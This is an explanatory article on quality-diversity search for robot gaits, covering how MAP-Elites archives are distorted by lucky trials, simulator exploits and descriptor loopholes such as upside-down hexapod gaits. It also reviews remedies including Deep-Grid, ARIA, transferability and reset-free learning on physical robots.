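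Changing the robot model so that the lower legs no longer extend above the knees would test Brych and Cully's account, which implies that upside-down gaits should then become slower or disappear. A second experiment could add a posture condition to the fitness function. The walker in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* would suit this test because it already has scores with and without such a condition. Running the same search with each score would show how many unintended gaits the condition removes and how many cells it leaves empty.

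## Retesting archived gaits in simulation and on real robots

An archive stores one distance and one set of duty factors for each gait, usually from a single trial. Retesting can show whether those numbers are reliable, but each kind of test exposes different errors. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating a trial from the same starting position gives the same result even if the gait is an exploit, so the tester has to change something, such as the starting position, the simulator or the robot.

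| Second test | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulator, with varied starting positions or noisy readings | gaits that hold a cell through one lucky trial | exploits that work from every starting position |
| A different simulator | exploits of an error in the first simulator | errors that both simulators share |
| The physical robot | simulator exploits and faulty simulated readings | descriptor loopholes, and faults in the robot's own sensors |
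| Video, or a measurement of posture | descriptor loopholes | exploits that look like normal walking |

The elbow-walking hexapod might pass the first three tests, and its team would still not have meant to ask for it.

### Elites that hold a cell through one lucky trial

Many researchers vary their simulated trials by starting the robot's joints in slightly different positions or adding noise to the sensor readings, because real robots and sensors vary too. The same controller can then produce different distances and duty factors from trial to trial, but MAP-Elites tests it once and files it by the result of that trial.

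*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) explains why this favours lucky solutions. If an elite's recorded score came from an unusually good trial, a newcomer with a better average may never beat it, and the algorithm never retests the elite.

The settings of the 2015 hexapod experiment would make this worse in a noisy simulation. Each of the roughly 500 identical copies of an average elite would be an accidental retest of the same gait. The algorithm stores a retest only if it comes out faster, so the recorded speed would rise towards the best of about 500 readings. With normally distributed noise, that is about three standard deviations above the gait's average speed.

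Luck also affects which cell a gait lands in. Flageat and Cully cite Engebraaten and colleagues, who found that MAP-Elites favours solutions with highly variable descriptors, because these turn up in several cells and so survive more easily. They are also more likely to get into cells that are hard to reach. Suppose a hexapod controller normally walks upright but flips the robot over in one trial in a thousand. One such trial is enough to put it in the all-zero cell.

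Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, measured how often elites are in the wrong cell. They added noise to the scores and descriptors in three tasks, including one with a simulated hexapod whose solutions were sorted by the robot's final position rather than by foot contact. After the search, they ran the solution in each cell 50 more times and moved it to the cell that matched its average results. Fewer than 20% of the elites from ordinary MAP-Elites had been in the right cell.

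This figure depends heavily on cell size. The grids had about 10,000 cells each, so if both descriptors were scaled to a range of 1, each cell was about 0.01 wide, the same size as the noise. That noise alone would leave only about 14% of solutions in their true cells, even if the search did not favour lucky ones. The duty-factor grid is much coarser, with values 0.25 apart, so the same noise on all six duty factors would leave roughly 80% of gaits in the right cells.

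In both studies, Flageat and Cully added noise to the hexapod's readings after the simulation, so the noise did not change how the robot moved. Repeated trials in that task correct a measurement error but do not show whether a gait is reliable. For the simulated walker and ant, the 2023 study instead varied the starting positions and speeds of the joints, which makes some controllers fall more often than others. For example, if the wrong leg starts high, a controller that hops on one leg is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally.

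Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, sorted the walker's gaits by the duty factor of each foot, which is the fraction of time the foot touches the ground. They divided each foot's duty factor into 32 intervals, which makes 1,024 cells. They ran every stored controller 1,024 more times and re-sorted the controllers by their average duty factors. They call the original archive "illusory" and the re-sorted one "corrected". For each controller in the corrected archive, they then estimated the probability that a new trial would land in its cell.

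For ordinary MAP-Elites, these probabilities added up to about 20, which is the number of gaits expected to land in their listed cells if every gait in the corrected archive were run once more. The grid has 1,024 cells. The cells are narrow, so a gait can miss its cell by a small margin, but the archive is still very unreliable.

Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison included a method that only drew random controllers and sorted them into the grid. They tested each stored solution 512 more times and recomputed each archive's total score, which rises with both the number of filled cells and the quality of the solutions. On the walker, the random method then scored higher than MAP-Elites. Much of MAP-Elites' apparent gain from mutation and selection was therefore luck that disappeared on retesting.

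### Repeated trials and deeper cells

One remedy is to test every new gait several times and use its average score. Averaging over 50 trials reduces the noise about sevenfold but requires 50 times as much testing. Flageat and Cully found that this worked surprisingly badly. With only 256 trials per generation, it even did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. They suggest that early gaits are often unreliable but still useful as stepping stones, and that strict testing keeps them out of the archive.

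Their alternative, Archive-sampling, admits new solutions after one trial and retests them later. In every generation, the algorithm empties the archive, runs each stored solution once more and puts it back according to the average of all its trials so far, so a solution that got in by luck soon loses its place. However, a new solution with one good trial can displace one that has performed well many times. A second version reduces this problem by giving new solutions about as many trials as the typical stored solution has had. These two methods did best on the ant, the hardest of the four tasks.

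Deep-Grid, the method from the 2020 study, avoids repeated trials. Each cell holds up to 50 solutions. A new solution always enters its cell, and if the cell is full, it replaces a randomly chosen one, regardless of the old solution's score. The algorithm chooses a parent by picking a cell at random and then favouring higher-scoring solutions within it.

A gait that landed in a cell by luck has offspring that mostly land elsewhere, so its descendants tend to disappear from that cell. The offspring of a reliable gait keep landing in the same cell and gradually fill it with similar gaits. Deep-Grid misplaced only about 20% of its cells, but it can lose its best solution at any time. In the later comparison, it did best on the arm, hexapod and walker tasks but poorly on the ant.

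Grillotti and colleagues repair an archive after the search has finished. Their algorithm, ARIA, runs many slightly altered versions of a stored controller and moves the controller towards the versions that did best. It ranks every trial that lands in the target cell above every trial that misses it, then ranks the trials inside the cell by fitness and those outside by how close they came to it.

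Starting from a MAP-Elites archive of the walker, ARIA reached a sum of probabilities of 562. A separate, longer run of ordinary MAP-Elites, with as many trials as ARIA used, reached about 20, and a method that tested each new solution 32 times during the search reached 124. But ARIA's archive was not much better at walking than that of the longer MAP-Elites run, with a total score of 81 against 67, while the method that tested new solutions 32 times scored 169. ARIA also needs many trials, about 230 million for the walker.

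Reliable gaits can be slower. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of one gait that reliably reaches 90% of the maximum speed and another that is faster but falls more often. Neither is better in general, so the paper's method lets the user state a preference and searches for gaits that satisfy it.

None of these methods checks posture, and some may favour odd gaits. A robot that slides on its belly or back cannot fall over, so its results may vary less than those of an upright runner. A method that rewards repeatable results would then tend to keep it. After improving the stored controllers, ARIA fills empty cells by altering a gait from a neighbouring cell until its readings fit the empty one. This puts more direct pressure on extreme cells than MAP-Elites does, because any gait that fits the empty cell ranks above every gait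 that misses it, regardless of speed. If a robot can reach the all-zero cell only by turning over, ARIA would optimise for a dependable way of turning over.

Averages can also mislead when a gait has two outcomes. If a hexapod stays upright in half its trials, with duty factors of 0.5, and flips over in the other half, with duty factors of 0, its average is 0.25. The corrected archive would list it as a gait that keeps each foot on the ground a quarter of the time, which happens in none of the trials. The probability score used by Grillotti and colleagues would reveal the error, because no trial would land in the cell for 0.25. Flageat and Cully acknowledge the problem and mention a different kind of median as a possible solution, but decided it would take too long to compute.

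### How far a simulated gait walks in reality

Repeating a simulation cannot correct an error that is present in every trial. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured how large such errors can be for a four-legged robot with eight motors. They modelled the robot in the Bullet physics engine and ran a search with no archive and a single score, the distance covered in 10 seconds. A motion-capture system measured the physical robot's movement.

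The controller was simple enough for the team to study completely. Each motor followed a sine wave, and the whole gait depended on two numbers, p₁ and p₂:

$$\alpha(i,t) = \frac{5\pi}{12}\,\mathrm{dir}(i)\,p_1 - \frac{5\pi}{12}\,p_2 \sin\big(2\pi t - \phi(i)\big)$$

Here α is the angle of motor i at time t, dir(i) is 1 or −1 depending on the leg, and φ(i) shifts the lower motor of each leg by a quarter of a cycle. The first number sets the angle around which the legs swing, and the second sets how far they swing.

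The best simulated controllers from ten runs covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the physical robot, about a third as far. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality, so some controllers probably worked fairly well while others hardly moved the robot.

The team then tried 5,500 combinations of the two numbers in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulated results had four main peaks, but the real results had only one important one. One of the simulated peaks lay in a region where the real robot did very badly. The gaits there were simulator exploits, because their high scores came from the simulator's errors. Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the simulation of contact and slipping, and note that gaits in which the robot is often off balance are harder to simulate accurately.

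A search for speed alone can therefore find simulator exploits, even with no demand for diversity. Many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, but a search that returns only its best controller may return one from a peak that does not transfer to the real robot. An archive might keep gaits from several peaks if their descriptors differ, and a few physical trials could then identify one that works.

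### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Mouret and colleagues use these measurements to explain their transferability approach, which tries to keep the search where the simulator is accurate. A transferability function takes a description of a gait and returns a score for how closely the simulation matches reality. The team computed this score across the whole range of the quadruped's two numbers, but doing so for most robots would take too many physical trials, so the approach estimates the function from a few.

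The search starts with a population of 40 controllers in simulation and runs for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the team picks the controller that differs most from the others, runs it on the physical robot and compares its path with the simulated path. The algorithm uses these tests to estimate how well each untested controller will transfer to the robot, giving more weight to tested controllers that behave similarly. It judges similarity by the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the robot's final heading, all measured in simulation.

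The search then maximises simulated distance and estimated transferability at the same time. At the end, the user sets a minimum transferability and takes the fastest controller above it.

This approach produced better gaits on the physical robot than either searching directly on the robot with 20 physical trials or taking the best simulated controller and improving it with ten steps of adjustment on hardware. Its best gaits covered nearly the same distance in simulation as on the robot. However, it missed the fastest gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality.

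Learning where a simulator fails may be easier than learning a model to replace it. Mouret and colleagues give the example of simulated robots that jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. A simple limit on the height of the robot's centre would identify these gaits, whereas predicting how far the real robot would travel requires a good model of its physics. They also discuss Jakobi's older method of hiding badly modelled effects in noise so that a search cannot rely on them, which works only if the researcher knows which effects to hide.

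A transferability score would not remove a descriptor loophole. If a crawling or upside-down gait failed on the physical robot, the algorithm could use average height to help it avoid similar gaits. But if the gait worked, its high transferability would make the search more likely to keep it.

### Physical trials of the hexapod's archive

The hexapod recovery experiments used a similar idea after the search instead of during it. Cully and colleagues kept the whole simulated archive and let the physical robot correct its predictions. The method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, treats each simulated speed as a first guess and learns how far the guesses are from the truth. After one physical trial of the gait χ, the predicted speed of any other gait x becomes approximately:

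$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\big(p_{\text{real}} - P(\chi)\big)$$

P is the simulated speed, p_real is the measured speed, and k measures how similar two gaits' duty factors are. k also determines how far a failed elbow gait would affect its neighbours. With more trials, the method combines all the differences between measured and simulated speed in the same way.

If a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 m/s reaches only 0.10 m/s on the robot, the predicted speed of a gait whose duty factor differs by 0.5 in one leg drops by about 0.12 m/s. Predictions for more similar gaits drop further. Cully and colleagues calculated that one test changes the predictions of about 10% of the archive, or about 1,300 gaits, by at least a quarter of the full correction. If a family of exploits occupied one part of the grid, a single failure could therefore steer the robot away from most of them.

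The robot chooses its next trial based partly on a bonus for uncertain gaits. This bonus starts at 0.05 m/s for every gait and shrinks for gaits near those the robot has already tried. The search ends when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

The team tested six conditions, with five runs on each of eight archives sorted by duty factor. This made 240 runs in total.

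| Condition of the robot | Median speed with a gait from the archive | Handwritten tripod gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.22 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.21 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.30 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

These speeds show that the archives contained gaits that worked on hardware, even though the search had used only a simulation of an undamaged robot. The robot reached the 20-trial limit without meeting the 90% rule in only 2 of the 240 runs.

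The number of trials also gives a rough measure of the reality gap. The undamaged robot first tried the fastest gait in the archive, and the search would have ended there if that gait had kept at least 90% of its simulated speed. At least 95% of these runs needed two or more trials, so the fastest simulated gait almost always lost more than a tenth of its speed on the real robot. Some loss is likely because the fastest gait in an archive tends to have an inflated score, as the earlier calculation of the largest of many errors suggests. The loss was still much smaller than the quadruped's, at least for the gaits that the robot finally chose.

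The runs cannot show what share of the archived gaits work in reality. Judging by the median number of trials, the robot made about 1,500 physical trials across all 240 runs, while the eight archives held more than 100,000 gaits. The robot also chose which gaits to try by their predicted speed and stopped once it had found a good one, so a slow exploit could have stayed in the archive without affecting a run.

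Testing a random sample of gaits on the robot would answer this question quickly. A physical trial took about eight seconds, so 100 gaits would take less than 15 minutes, apart from repairs and repositioning. That would be enough to estimate the share of gaits that keep, say, at least half their simulated speed to within about 10 percentage points. Testing all 265 cells in which the hexapod walks on at most two feet would take about 35 minutes, if the archive had filled them.

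Cully and colleagues made 80 further runs with archives sorted by body orientation instead of duty factor, on the undamaged robot and on one with an unpowered leg. They report no important difference in the results. These archives could have contained unnoticed upside-down gaits, because the body-orientation descriptor does not reveal a flip. The successful runs show only that any such gaits did not stop the robot from finding a good gait.

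In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let a damaged hexapod correct its archive while walking to a series of targets. The archive stored a movement for each gait, and after every short walk the robot updated its estimates of where the other gaits would take it. A planner then chose the next gait based on the obstacles and the uncertainty of each estimate. A gait that turns the robot left instead of moving it forward is still useful once the robot has an accurate estimate of where it leads. Simulator errors do less harm here because the robot needs correct predictions more than high simulated scores.

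### False distances after a flip

Physical tests also have measurement errors. Cully and colleagues compared the hexapod's camera-based distance estimates with hand measurements for 40 gaits and found that the typical estimate was only 2.2% too low. A few estimates were much too low, which made good gaits look bad but did little harm because the robot tried others.

The readings after a flip were more dangerous because they could be wrong by metres. A reading of 5 m in a 5-second trial would mean a speed of 1 m/s, about three times the robot's normal best. Without a correction, the robot would have accepted that gait at once and kept using it while lying on its back. This error would have come from measurement on the real robot, not from a simulator. The team prevented the worst of these errors by setting any distance below 0 or above 2 m to zero.

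The limit of 2 m corresponds to 0.4 m/s, about the speed of the fastest gaits in the simulated archives. A real gait faster than that would have scored zero, but this probably mattered little, since 95% of the runs on the undamaged robot ended with a speed of 0.36 m/s or less. The rule could also miss a false reading between 0 and 2 m. If a flipped robot recorded 1.5 m, the software would treat it as a gait of 0.3 m/s. An accelerometer can show which way is down, so it would catch a flip without relying on the camera.

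If an upside-down gait covered a metre but the rule set its distance to zero, the robot would also lower its predictions for similar gaits.

### Archives learned without a simulator

The most direct way to avoid simulator exploits is to build the archive on the robot itself. But quality-diversity searches usually need millions of trials, and someone normally has to return the robot to its starting position after each one. Lim and colleagues designed their reset-free method to address this problem, using a learned model to choose safe gaits.

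In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) used quality-diversity search to build an archive on a real four-legged robot in two hours. As far as they know, it was the first such search to run directly on a physical robot without a simulator. The robot had 12 motors and 24 control parameters, and each trial lasted 5 seconds. A motion-capture system measured the robot's movement. The descriptor was the robot's final position, and the score measured how closely its final heading matched a smooth arc from start to finish.

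The robot learned inside a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. If it left the circle, it chose gaits from the archive that would bring it back, and training stopped if it went more than 0.75 m from the centre. The team compared the full method with three simpler versions:

| Version | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| Full method | 600 |
| Without the learned model | 1,400 |
| Without the return to the circle | about 100 |
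| MAP-Elites, with neither | about 100 |

The full method ran fewer trials than the version without a model because training the model took time, but both reached similar coverage. The two versions that could not return to the circle stopped early because the robot walked out of the area. This left MAP-Elites with far fewer trials, which partly explains its poor result, and the comparison does not show how good its archive would be after the same number of trials. Smith and colleagues trained each version only four times. They also used the archives to steer the robot through a maze, where the two versions that could return to the circle did best.

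The learned model can be wrong, and a search inside it could exploit its errors much as it would exploit a simulator's. But a gait enters the main archive only after the robot has performed it, and the archive records what the robot did. An exploit of the model therefore wastes a trial but doesn't give the gait a false score.

Lucky trials remain a problem on hardware. Smith and colleagues update a gait's stored result whenever the robot uses that gait to return to the circle, and give the new result 80% of the weight. This soon corrects the results of gaits the robot uses often, but a gait it never uses again keeps the result of its first trial.

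The descriptor can also still be exploited, because a robot's final position does not depend on its posture. A robot that dragged itself along on its back could fill a cell if it ended up in the right place with the right heading. Instead of checking posture, the team restricted how far the hips could swing horizontally to make the robot less likely to turn upside down. This restriction also excludes any upright gait that needs a wider swing.

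A gait can also depend on the conditions in one laboratory. The robot's power and data cables might have steadied some gaits and held others back. An archive learned on one floor may fail on another, as the 2015 team found after the university waxed their floor. Such gaits would be real, since the robot performed them, but their scores would not hold elsewhere.

Hardware archives are still too small to show whether a physical hexapod can reach the most extreme cells. Even if each of 1,400 trials landed in a new cell, they would fill only 9% of the 15,625 cells in the duty-factor grid. Someone with one of the original archives could test the elbow gait much faster by running its stored controller on a physical hexapod and filming the robot from the side to see whether it flips over and how far it moves.
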